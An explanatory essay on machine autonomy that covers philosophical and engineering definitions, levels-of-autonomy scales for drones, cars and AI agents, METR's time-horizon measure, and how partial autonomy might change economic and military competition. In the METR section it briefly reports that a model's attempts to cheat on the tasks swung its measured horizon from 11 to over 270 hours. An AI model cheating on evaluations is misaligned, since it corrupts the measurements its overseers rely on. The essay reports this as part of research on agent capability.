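# Machine autonomy, and whether partial autonomy changes the rules of economic, military and political competition

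## What does it mean to call a machine autonomous?

Machine autonomy is the extent to which a machine performs a function without human involvement. People apply the term to robot vacuum cleaners, aircraft autopilots, driverless cars and some weapons, but they mean different things by it. Engineers mostly mean that a machine works for a time with nobody steering it. Philosophers, who used the word long before engineers did, mean that an agent governs itself by laws it accepts as its own. Nearly all machines now in use are only partly autonomous. They do some steps alone, while people choose the goals, approve actions or deal with exceptions. Whether partial autonomy changes how firms, armies and states compete depends a good deal on which steps the machines have taken over.

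A drone attack in Ukraine shows why it is hard to say whether a machine is autonomous. In 2025 a surveillance drone spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses at Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A Ukrainian pilot tried to hit the site with ordinary quadcopters, but Russian jammers stopped him twice. A second pilot, Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee, a drone supplied by a venture led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Lipa's navigator confirmed the target by comparing the camera picture with a digital map. Lipa locked on and flipped a switch. The drone lost its signal on the way down, but its software kept the building in view and kept correcting heading and speed until the drone exploded against an outer wall. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes the attack but does not establish whether it hurt anyone.

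Nobody was steering the drone for the last stretch of that flight, and nobody could have called it back, but two men had picked the building, checked it and decided to attack. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, Reuters, 2025) describes the same technique in dozens of Ukrainian systems and gives the government's position that a human must take any decision to strike. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a different case, in which ten drones reportedly cut their own radio link, searched for targets and attacked what they found. The claim comes from one Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. If it is true, the machines made the decision that Lipa and his navigator had made themselves, though both kinds of drone are ordinarily called "autonomous."

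### Self-legislation and working unaided

"Autonomy" joins the Greek words for "self" and "law". In antiquity it meant a state's right to make its own laws, free from foreign rulers and domestic tyrants. Immanuel Kant applied the term to persons, arguing that a rational will is subject to a moral law of which it can regard itself as the author. In *Normgiving Technology?*, a philosophical history of the term, Gransche adds that people don't have to invent the rules themselves to be autonomous. Tradition and society supply most of them, and a person exercises autonomy by acknowledging some as binding and rejecting others. Heteronomy is the opposite condition, living under laws set by someone else.

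The engineering sense of autonomy is much less demanding than the philosophical one. *Autonomy*, a short University of Queensland guide for lawyers, defines a system as autonomous in the engineering sense if it can sense its environment and act in it towards certain goals without real-time interaction with an operator. Designers and operators set those goals. The guide also points out that even people can fall short of the philosophical standard, since illness or pressure from others can deprive patients of the autonomy on which medical ethics rests.

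Gransche thinks that these two senses have very little in common beyond the word, and that engineers who speak of autonomous machines are using a metaphor, usually without noticing. He argues that a person can accept that a rule is valid and applies to everyone, yet still refuse to follow it today, which no robot can do. A car with Kantian autonomy might refuse to drive to Munich because it would rather stay in the garage, and nobody would have any use for such a car. A navigation system "decides" on a route only metaphorically, since it picks among routes by criteria that somebody else set. A machine learning system can revise its own criteria, but it does so under learning rules that come from outside.

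He also worries that if a machine seems to follow its own laws, people lose sight of who wrote those laws and stop asking who gave them the right. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020) raise a related concern in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*. In engineering, "autonomy" describes how a device works, whereas in human affairs it carries norms, so a speaker who mixes the two senses can end up ascribing human values to a tool. Gransche quotes an example from a US Air Force Research Laboratory paper, which distinguishes autonomous systems from automatic ones by crediting the former with free will.

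All this seems right about the machines, but it is a weaker objection to calling them autonomous. As Gransche himself points out, Kant had already transferred the word from states to individuals, so anyone who cites Kant to correct the engineers can be corrected in turn by citing the Greeks. The borrowed word should be judged by whether it describes something real about machines.

Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, argues that machine autonomy is a matter of control. Governing a machine has long meant controlling it. The Watt governor, for example, regulates the speed of a steam engine. A self-governing machine is then one that controls some relevant part of its own activity. Wheeler adds that to lack autonomy is to have one's behaviour controlled from outside, so compromised autonomy is at least in part compromised control. Control does not require command of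 every force at work, since a footballer who uses the wind to bend a free kick controls the shot without controlling the wind. Control also comes in degrees, whereas self-legislation, as Kant describes it, hardly does.

Wheeler borrows an account of degrees of autonomy from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. On her analysis, a system is more autonomous the more its past experience has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, the more those mechanisms arise by self-organisation inside the system, and the more the system can examine and alter them. A well-known computer simulation of flocking illustrates self-organisation. Its virtual birds keep together and flow round obstacles, although each follows only three local rules about distance and speed. Wheeler adds that even a system that scored high on all three criteria would fall short of being an agent with its own plan of life.

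The Bumblebee drone at Borysivka would probably score low on every one of Boden's criteria, yet it alone controlled the last stretch of its flight. "Control" evidently covers two things: how far the behaviour originates inside the machine, and whether any person can still direct it. In a contest between opponents, the second matters more, because jamming the link between a pilot and a drone works only while the drone depends on that link.

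Wheeler's reply to the metaphor objection fails on a richer notion of control, which Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, takes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. For them, a person is responsible for an action only if he or she has "guidance control" over it. The process that produces the action must respond to reasons, including moral ones, and the person must have made that process his or her own by accepting responsibility for it. Battaglia holds that machines can meet neither condition in the proper way, because both presuppose a life among others who demand and give reasons. Wheeler's reply therefore relies on the kind of control a Watt governor has, which is enough to describe who or what is steering but not to assign blame.

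### Would a truly autonomous machine have to be ethical?

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, instead keep the Kantian sense of autonomy, apply it to machines, and conclude that a truly autonomous machine could not act unethically.

Hooker and Kim call behaviour autonomous action only if it can be explained both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite has only a chemical and biological explanation. When a person holds her breath to stop the hiccups, her behaviour has a neurological explanation, but it can also be explained by her reasons. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and Hooker and Kim claim that ethical principles are just necessary conditions for that coherence. They conclude that autonomous action cannot be unethical.

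The argument depends mainly on the claim about ethical principles, which is illustrated with lying. If someone lies merely because it is convenient, and convenience justifies the lie for her, then it justifies lying for anyone in the same position. But if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and she would have no reason to lie. She is therefore both adopting a policy and not adopting it. A self-driving ambulance that used its siren to save time on routine trips would be inconsistent in the same way, because other drivers would stop making room if all ambulances did this. Another principle forbids interfering with other agents' plans, because an agent that does so for certain reasons endorses the same interference with its own plans by anyone who has those reasons.

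This argument depends heavily on its definition of action. If unethical behaviour is never action, the person who lies for convenience has not acted, and her lie belongs in the same category as a hiccup. That is hard to square with blaming her for it. The argument about interference also has a gap. An agent that seizes land from anyone too weak to hold it, and is prepared to lose its own land to someone stronger, has a brutal policy, but it is not obvious that the policy is contradictory. Kantians have replies to such cases. Hooker and Kim do not claim to defend the underlying theory of action fully; they ask the reader to accept it and see what follows.

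The more important limit, which they state themselves, is that a machine free from human control can ignore any code of ethics its makers install. They call this freedom independence and distinguish it from autonomy, but engineers, standards bodies and legislators usually mean independence when they say autonomy. California's statute on driverless cars, for instance, defines autonomous technology by its capability to drive without a person's active control or monitoring. So the theorem, if it is one, gives no assurance about the machines that people call autonomous. It amounts to advice that designers should not make a machine independent unless it can produce coherent reasons and test them.

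By Hooker and Kim's standard, the Bumblebee is not autonomous, because they count a neural network's output as a cause of a robot's behaviour and not as a reason for it. (Systems built on language models can now print reasons alongside their actions, but those reasons may not explain the actions.) For machines like the Bumblebee, Hooker and Kim would apply the ethical tests to the human designer. Gransche, who thinks the idea of a self-legislating machine is confused, also focuses on the people behind the machine.

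### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Engineers and soldiers use finer terms, which cause trouble of their own. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015), the defence analyst Paul Scharre sorts them by the complexity of the machine. "Automatic" describes simple mechanical responses, as in a tripwire, a toaster or an old thermostat, and "automated" describes more complex systems that follow rules, such as a programmable thermostat. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves or learn, and whose behaviour nobody could have predicted from the code. Gransche distinguishes automated from autonomous systems by whether they plan. An automated system runs through alternatives that somebody programmed in advance, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output, while an autonomous one can choose among several sequences of actions to reach a goal it has been given.

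Neither line is firm. Scharre classes self-driving cars as automated, while Californian law calls them autonomous. An outside observer sometimes cannot tell which word fits. When early videos showed Ukrainian drones hitting their targets after the radio link broke down, TWZ's *Automated terminal attack capability appears to be making its way* pointed out that the drones might only have been holding their course on autopilot. Tracking a locked object takes much more computing than flying straight, but the two look the same when the target is stationary.

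Familiarity probably also shifts the borders. Scharre says only that they are unclear, but his examples suggest it. He lists airbags, anti-lock brakes and seat-belt retractors among the automated or autonomous functions of an ordinary car. All three act without asking the driver, and faster than any driver could, yet hardly anyone would call an airbag autonomous in conversation. His example of a machine that some would call autonomous because it learns is the Nest, a household thermostat, and a buyer today is likely to think of it as a thermostat. People seem to reserve "autonomous" for machines they are not yet used to, in which case the label is a poor guide to how much a machine does alone.

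### Three things that vary separately

Scharre argues that people use "autonomy" for three different properties: the human's role in controlling the machine, the machine's complexity, and the kind of decision the machine takes over. A machine can rank high on one and low on another, so he suggests that we stop looking for a single scale.

Three terms describe a person's role in a machine's operation. A person is *in the loop* when the machine must wait for approval before each action, *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it, and *out of the loop* when nobody can intervene in time. The table applies Scharre's dimensions to three machines. One of them, the purchasing agent, is an invented system, built on a language model, that makes its own plan and carries it out with software tools.

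| Machine | Human's place | Complexity | Decision handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical thermostat in an empty house | Out of the loop | Very low | When to switch the heating on |
| Landmine | Out of the loop | Very low | When to explode, and so whom to kill |
| Purchasing agent whose orders a manager must approve | In the loop | High | Which suppliers to compare and what to propose |

The thermostat and the mine differ only in the last column: the thermostat can leave a room cold, while the mine can kill someone. The purchasing agent is by far the most intelligent of the three but has the least freedom to act. If the manager stops checking each order and only monitors the account, the agent's classification changes from "in the loop" to "on the loop", though its code stays the same. However intelligent a machine is, it gains control of a decision only when someone hands that decision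 over.

A pilot can be in, on and out of the loop during a single flight. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, makes a module that lets a pilot place a cursor on a vehicle and then release the drone to pursue it. Until the release, the pilot is in the loop, because nothing happens without him. In a field test that the New York Times watched, the test pilot let the drone dive at a moving car and took back control at the last moment, more than once, which put him on the loop. If the link had failed during the dive, he would have been out of the loop. So it is fair to ask anyone who says a weapon "keeps a human in the loop" which action they mean and up to what moment.

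A person in the loop does not necessarily have much control. Battaglia, following the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, notes that a person may be able to influence some parts of a system but not the parts that matter more. It can also be unclear what kind of decision the machine is making. A Ukrainian pilot quoted by Pavlov and Hunder said his guidance software has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he sets a point some way from a car during the approach, the software adjusts to the car. The pilot surely chose the target, but the software helped determine exactly what it was.

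### A function and a setting

In Scharre's view, calling a machine autonomous is meaningless until one names the task. A self-driving car finds its own route, but the passenger chooses the destination. The Queensland guide divides an aircraft's operation into tasks in the same way. A simple autopilot holds course and altitude, a better one plots a route around obstacles, and some systems land the plane, but people still load, refuel and maintain it. People could agree to call an aircraft autonomous once it taxis, takes off, navigates and lands by itself, but the label would be shorthand for a list of functions that someone had judged critical.

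Calling a machine autonomous can hide the tasks it cannot do on its own, as an accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows. An Uber test car, driving in autonomous mode with a safety driver on board, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to Wheeler's account of the preliminary investigation, the software detected her six seconds before the impact and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before the impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but it could not make the car do so. Uber's engineers had not given the software control of emergency braking because they feared that false alarms would make the car behave erratically, and they had also switched off the manufacturer's own system. The car in "autonomous mode" was therefore autonomous in steering and ordinary driving but not in emergency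 braking.

A machine's autonomy depends as much on its setting as on its function. Scharre judged in 2015 that undersea vehicles could already carry out missions without direct supervision because the water holds few obstacles. Ground vehicles could follow a leader in convoy but could not yet find their way through cluttered terrain without a radio link. An aircraft cut off from its operators could strike preprogrammed fixed targets, but it still needed a person for targets of opportunity. The NORDA test is good evidence of autonomous pursuit of a lone car in daylight, at low speed, with no trees or power lines in the way, but it provides little evidence about pursuing a convoy in a town at night.

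For reasons like these, some official bodies have turned against general ratings of autonomy. Writers often define "levels" of autonomy, but Scharre reports that these levels agreed with one another so rarely that the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, dropped the concept in its 2012 report on autonomy. A group of NATO countries likewise recommended describing a system's functions as autonomous, rather than the whole vehicle. By that approach, the drone at Borysivka was fully autonomous in steering through jamming towards a building, but had no autonomy in choosing the building, which the crew had already marked.

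## Where does partial autonomy end and full autonomy begin?

The Defense Science Board rejected levels of autonomy in 2012, but engineers, carmakers and AI researchers still use them and create new ones. The scales put the start of full autonomy at different points, mostly because they measure different things. Some are based on who makes a decision, some on who must take over when the machine fails, and some on how much a user can still do once the machine is running.

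### Scales for supervised machines and cars

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater machines. Its ten levels describe how a person and a computer share a decision. In the wording that later became standard, the person does everything at level 1. The computer proposes a full list of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then reports what it did. It reports only on request at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

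The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for control, because it changes what happens when the person does nothing. If the supervisor falls asleep, a level 6 machine will still act, while a level 5 machine will not. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards.

A single number can't describe a machine that is good at finding things but doesn't decide what to do about them, so in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. An air defence system might find and rank incoming missiles by itself but fire only on an officer's order, which puts it high on the first two functions and low on the last. On this model there is no line between partial and full autonomy, only many mixed profiles and one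 extreme case in which the machine performs all four functions alone.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the six levels of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale for driving automation. At level 0 a person does all the driving. A level 1 car has one automated aid, and a level 2 car combines several while the driver stays engaged. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver in those conditions, and at level 5 it needs none in any conditions.

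SAE's "full" automation, level 5, requires much more than doing without a driver. Level 3 still needs a person standing by. Level 4 removes that need, and level 5 also removes the limits on where and when the car can drive. A shuttle that never needs a driver but never leaves a campus is therefore only at level 4, even though it does its whole task alone.

### Scales for AI agents

AI agents are systems that use a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. The term is loosely defined. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI defines agents by the result, as systems that accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic defines them by who directs the process. They also cite research in which some users misunderstood at what point they had to take over from an agent.

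*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) rates an agent by the role it leaves to its user. The paper gives the example of an agent that is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keeps the agent's model and tools the same at every level. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the research and asks for advice, and the user can comment but may have no way of taking control. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs consent for a consequential step. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the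 logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Because the model and tools stay the same, the level in this example is purely a choice by the agent's developers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead define autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction. They adapt the SAE levels to AI systems in general, from 0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates, to 5, where it can perform all tasks without oversight. They score three other properties separately: how much a system can affect its environment, how complex its goals are and how many kinds of task it can do. They give AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, a 3 for autonomy but only a 1 for its effect on the world, because it can change only the state of a game.

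### A drone, a robotaxi and a coding agent

The table shows ratings for three partly autonomous machines on three of these scales. The drone has terminal guidance, software like the Bumblebee's that takes over steering for the last stretch. The robotaxi can call on remote helpers, and the coding agent writes and runs software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave a Waymo robotaxi a 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older language model with tools, a 3. The other entries come from applying the published definitions.

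| Machine and moment | Sheridan and Verplank (1 to 10) | Feng and colleagues (1 to 5) | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, while the pilot picks a target | 1 | 1 | 1, for the drone as a whole |
| Drone, in its final dive with the link lost | 10 | 5, without the off-switch | 1, for the drone as a whole |
| Robotaxi on an ordinary trip | 9 | 5 for the passenger, 4 for the remote helper | 4 |
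| Coding agent whose user approves every action | 5 | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| Coding agent that runs without approvals | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The drone is the least autonomous of the three on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale and, during its dive, the most autonomous on Sheridan and Verplank's. Both ratings are defensible, because the drone does only one job alone but nobody can control it while it does that job. The low rating is more useful to a commander working out how many pilots he can spare, and the high one to an enemy deciding whether to rely on a jammer.

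A robotaxi's autonomy level depends on whose role is rated. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which would be the passenger. Because the passenger mostly watches, the car reaches level 5, but this rating leaves out the person in a control room who answers when the car is stuck. If that person counts as the user, the car is at level 4.

The coding agent's ratings differ for another reason. When its user turns off approvals, the agent moves up two levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and at least one on Feng and colleagues' scale. Its level on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale doesn't change, because the agent could already work through long tasks alone before the user allowed it to.

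### What a machine can do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) give every system separate scores for capability and permission. They work at ExxonMobil, and they base the scheme on an employee who knows how to do a job but still needs a signature before doing it. Capability runs from 1, for a tool that recognises patterns when someone calls it, to 5, for a system that could run an entire operation. Permission also has five levels. At level 1, people carry out the task and call on the agent for small pieces of it. At level 2, the agent only advises. At level 3, it acts, but people supervise and can generally reverse what it does. At level 4, people set goals and limits beforehand and don't approve individual steps. At level 5, they set only policies.

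Reviewers first assess capability, which sets the highest permission they may consider. They then choose a lower permission if the risk is unacceptable. An application that is too risky even at level 1 must be redesigned.

One of the company's systems repairs gaps in drilling data. It scores 4 for capability because it can break a request such as "find and fix data gaps" into steps, pass them to specialised agents and start the repair. Each agent scores only 3 by itself, so rating them separately would have understated the capability of the whole system. The company runs the system at permission level 3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. Another system helps engineers interpret roughly 20,000 field reports a year. It scores 3 for capability but may only give advice, at level 2, because engineers cannot easily check its conclusions against an independent record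 and cannot undo the installation of the wrong equipment down a well.

These cases show that a company can use the two scores to make decisions, but Zheng and colleagues don't compare errors or accidents with and without them. Their rule that capability limits permission is a policy, which people can ignore. Even a landmine, which can do very little, acts without anyone's approval. Feng and colleagues describe a harmless example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching. Competitors in a hurry can give a machine more freedom than it can handle, and cautious ones can give it less.

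### Reading autonomy from the code

Researchers have tried to measure autonomy from an agent's code, the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, and records of its use. Each method measures a different mix of what the agent can do and what it is allowed to do.

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assessed ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, by reading the code without running the agents. They scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, whether they consult a person, and how well a person can see what they are doing. Some of this information is easy to find in the code. For example, AutoGen has a setting for human input with three values, "always", "terminate" and "never".

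Eight of the ten applications got the highest score for actions, generally because they could run arbitrary code, and seven got the highest score for not consulting the user. One of those seven, Dream Team, had a separate agent that stayed in contact with a person while its other agents worked alone. Three raters agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On actions, however, kappa was only 0.30, partly because developers can add tools that don't appear in the framework's settings. Reading the code also can't settle whether an agent that asks permission before every mouse click is less autonomous than one that asks only after several searches have failed, because that depends on what the clicks do.

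Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent by running it. Evaluators would first give it a set of tasks to do without human involvement. If it reached a chosen success rate, it would count as level 5. If not, they would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passed. This would measure the least human involvement the agent needs, but an agent could fail the first round because it was incapable or because its developers had told it to wait for approval.

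### METR's time horizon

The most widely cited measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR has skilled people do each task and times them, has the model try the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

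p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, measured by how long they take people, rather than how long the model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. The people METR timed were new to each task, so the horizon is closer to what a newly hired contractor could do than to what someone who knows the project could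 do.

By May 2026 the best models were near the limit of what METR's test could measure. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. In June, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR (2026) treated the model's attempts to cheat. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

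The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and thirty minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

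A 50% success rate is the wrong standard for deciding whether to remove the last person from a process. METR also publishes an 80% horizon but not a 99% one, which would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Failures tend to cluster on particular tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell these groups apart in advance could hand over the first group and keep people on the others, but that would still be partial autonomy.

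According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so Naam is probably right that the chart overstates what models can do in real work, though the size of the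 gap is less certain.

### How much freedom users give

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines usage records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to see how much permission users give it. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let the agent run without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving every step (in the loop) to stepping in when something went wrong (on the loop).

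The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026. It rose smoothly even as new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

Some gap surely exists, but its size is hard to judge. Anthropic compares its turn lengths with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while acknowledging that the two aren't directly comparable. Turn length is the time an agent spends working, whereas METR's estimate is based on how long a person would need for the same task. The model also fails half the time on tasks at the five-hour horizon, so users have good reason to check in long before that. The evidence comes from a single company's product, and Claude itself made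 many of the classifications in the wider study.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each instruction led to about ten actions by the agent. Users who showed more knowledge of the subject got more work out of each instruction, so handing over more of the execution in this product doesn't necessarily mean understanding less of it.

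### Is full autonomy a real threshold?

One view is that autonomy is a matter of degree and that no machine quite reaches full autonomy. Robotaxis have remote helpers, aircraft have ground crews, and someone has to want the software a coding agent writes. Feng and colleagues add an argument about risk. Some AI companies' safety frameworks treat a system as more dangerous once it can complete certain tasks, such as earning its own money, without help. Suppose a level 5 agent can do this and a level 4 agent fails only because it needs one approval. If a user can give that approval with a click, the two agents are about equally risky, and a rule that separates them draws the line in the wrong place.

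The opposing view is that removing the last required person changes speed, cost and responsibility at once. When someone must approve every action, the work goes no faster than that person can read, the employer pays for that person's time, and a specific person has approved each action. Zheng and colleagues describe how responsibility changes across their permission levels. At level 3, a failure is an unwanted action that a supervisor may be able to catch or reverse. At level 4, nobody checks the steps, so failures come more often from a badly specified goal. At level 5, they come from the organisation's policies and its decision to delegate.

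Cihon and colleagues quote guidance from the US standards agency NIST under which a fully autonomous system accomplishes its mission "within a defined scope, without human intervention". Refuelling is outside the scope of flying, so an aircraft's flight can still be fully autonomous if a ground crew refuels it. But under this definition, anyone can make a machine count as fully autonomous by defining its scope narrowly enough.

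Feng and colleagues' argument about the approval click depends on how the approver behaves. If the approver always agrees immediately, the approval is a formality and the two agents carry similar risks, but if the approver sometimes refuses or is unavailable, it is a constraint. So whether the last human step matters is partly an empirical question about how often people refuse and how long the machine waits for them.

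When a machine takes over from a person, cost, speed and responsibility change together only if that same person was supplying the labour, causing the delay and answering for the result. A drone in its final dive no longer needs its radio link, but the attack still took up a pilot's time, and the pilot still chose the target. A coding agent on automatic approval no longer waits, but its user may be watching throughout and still has to decide whether to use the code. Taking the driver out of a taxi removes a wage and changes who must respond when something goes wrong, but the car drives no faster.

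AI may greatly speed up work even when it isn't fully autonomous and people still do much of the work. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though staff told it that research still advanced mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions. The estimated speedup is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

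## What would count as a change in the rules of competition?

Partial autonomy changes the rules of competition only if it changes who can enter a contest, what is scarce in it, how fast and in what order competitors move, or how far a small lead decides the outcome. A company that develops AI models twice as fast as before has gained on its rivals, but the rules may be the same. The companies may all still need the same chips and researchers, and the one with the best model may still win the customers.

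Whether a machine changes the rules of competition can depend on how people use it. *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts technologies that help organisations do what they already do with technologies that force them to do things differently. One of its examples is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented while it led the world in battleships. The British at first wanted carrier aircraft as spotters for the battleships, which would have made a battleship fleet better at its existing job. The American and Japanese navies instead treated the carrier as a floating airfield, and within a generation the battleship had lost its dominance.

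### Four tests

Under the entry test, a technology changes the rules if it changes who can compete, or who can be drawn into a contest against their will. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. With it, European navies could soon threaten countries that had been safe from them.

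Under the scarcity test, the rules have changed if competitors now run short of a different resource. Once armed forces relied on the internal combustion engine, they needed secure access to oil. Mass conscription under Napoleon similarly increased the need for manpower. According to CNAS, military power shifted from countries with small professional armies to those that could mobilise large parts of their population.

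A change in timing counts as a change in the rules if it affects whether competitors can respond to one another's moves, or in what order. A bidder can respond to a rival's bid in an open auction but not in a sealed one, so she bids differently even if the object and the bidders are the same. If everyone acts twice as fast and can still respond to everyone else, the contest is quicker but otherwise much the same.

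The decisiveness test is whether the side with a small lead wins more often or less often than before. A slightly stronger tennis player is more likely to win a five-set match than a single game. Changing the length of the match therefore changes her chances, even though neither player has improved.

A big enough improvement can pass one of these tests by itself. A machine that cuts the cost of competing by a tenth saves existing competitors money, but one that cuts it by nine tenths may bring in people who could never afford to compete before.

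The tests also make general claims easier to assess. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre, Molloy sees in Ukraine "a structural shift in the nature of military competition", in which success depends heavily on how quickly a country can design, build, adapt and counter uncrewed systems. This is mainly a claim about which resource is scarce. Testing it would mean checking whether armies now lose for lack of fast engineering when they used to lose for lack of something else. Counting drones wouldn't be enough, because an army can use many drones as a substitute for artillery shells.

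### What a small lead is worth

Economists have a formula for decisiveness. Gordon Tullock used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which firms or interest groups spend money on lobbying to win a monopoly or some other privilege. If the two sides have strengths *x* and *y*, the probability that *x* wins is

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the same approach covers combat, election campaigns, strikes and lawsuits. The result can also represent a share of the prize, as when firms divide a market.

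The exponent *r* sets how much a lead is worth. The table gives the stronger side's chance of winning for several values.

| r | 10 percent stronger | Twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% |
| 10 | 72% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 99% | Almost 100% |

At *r* = 1, a side with a 10 percent advantage wins only slightly more than half the time. At *r* = 10 it wins about 72 percent of the time, which at *r* = 1 would require it to be about 2.6 times as strong as its rival. Autonomy that raises *x* helps one side under the existing rules, while autonomy that raises *r* changes the rules for both sides.

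Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, explain the exponent in terms of noise. When *r* is close to zero, the outcome is almost entirely luck, and as *r* grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win. So anything that removes luck from a contest raises *r*. Adding rounds has a similar effect, as in tennis. At *r* = 1, a side with a 10 percent advantage has a 52.4 percent chance of winning a single round. If the rounds are independent, it has about a 72 percent chance of winning the majority of 151 rounds. Machines that let competitors fit many more rounds into the same contest could therefore make small leads more decisive without changing the competitors' relative strength.

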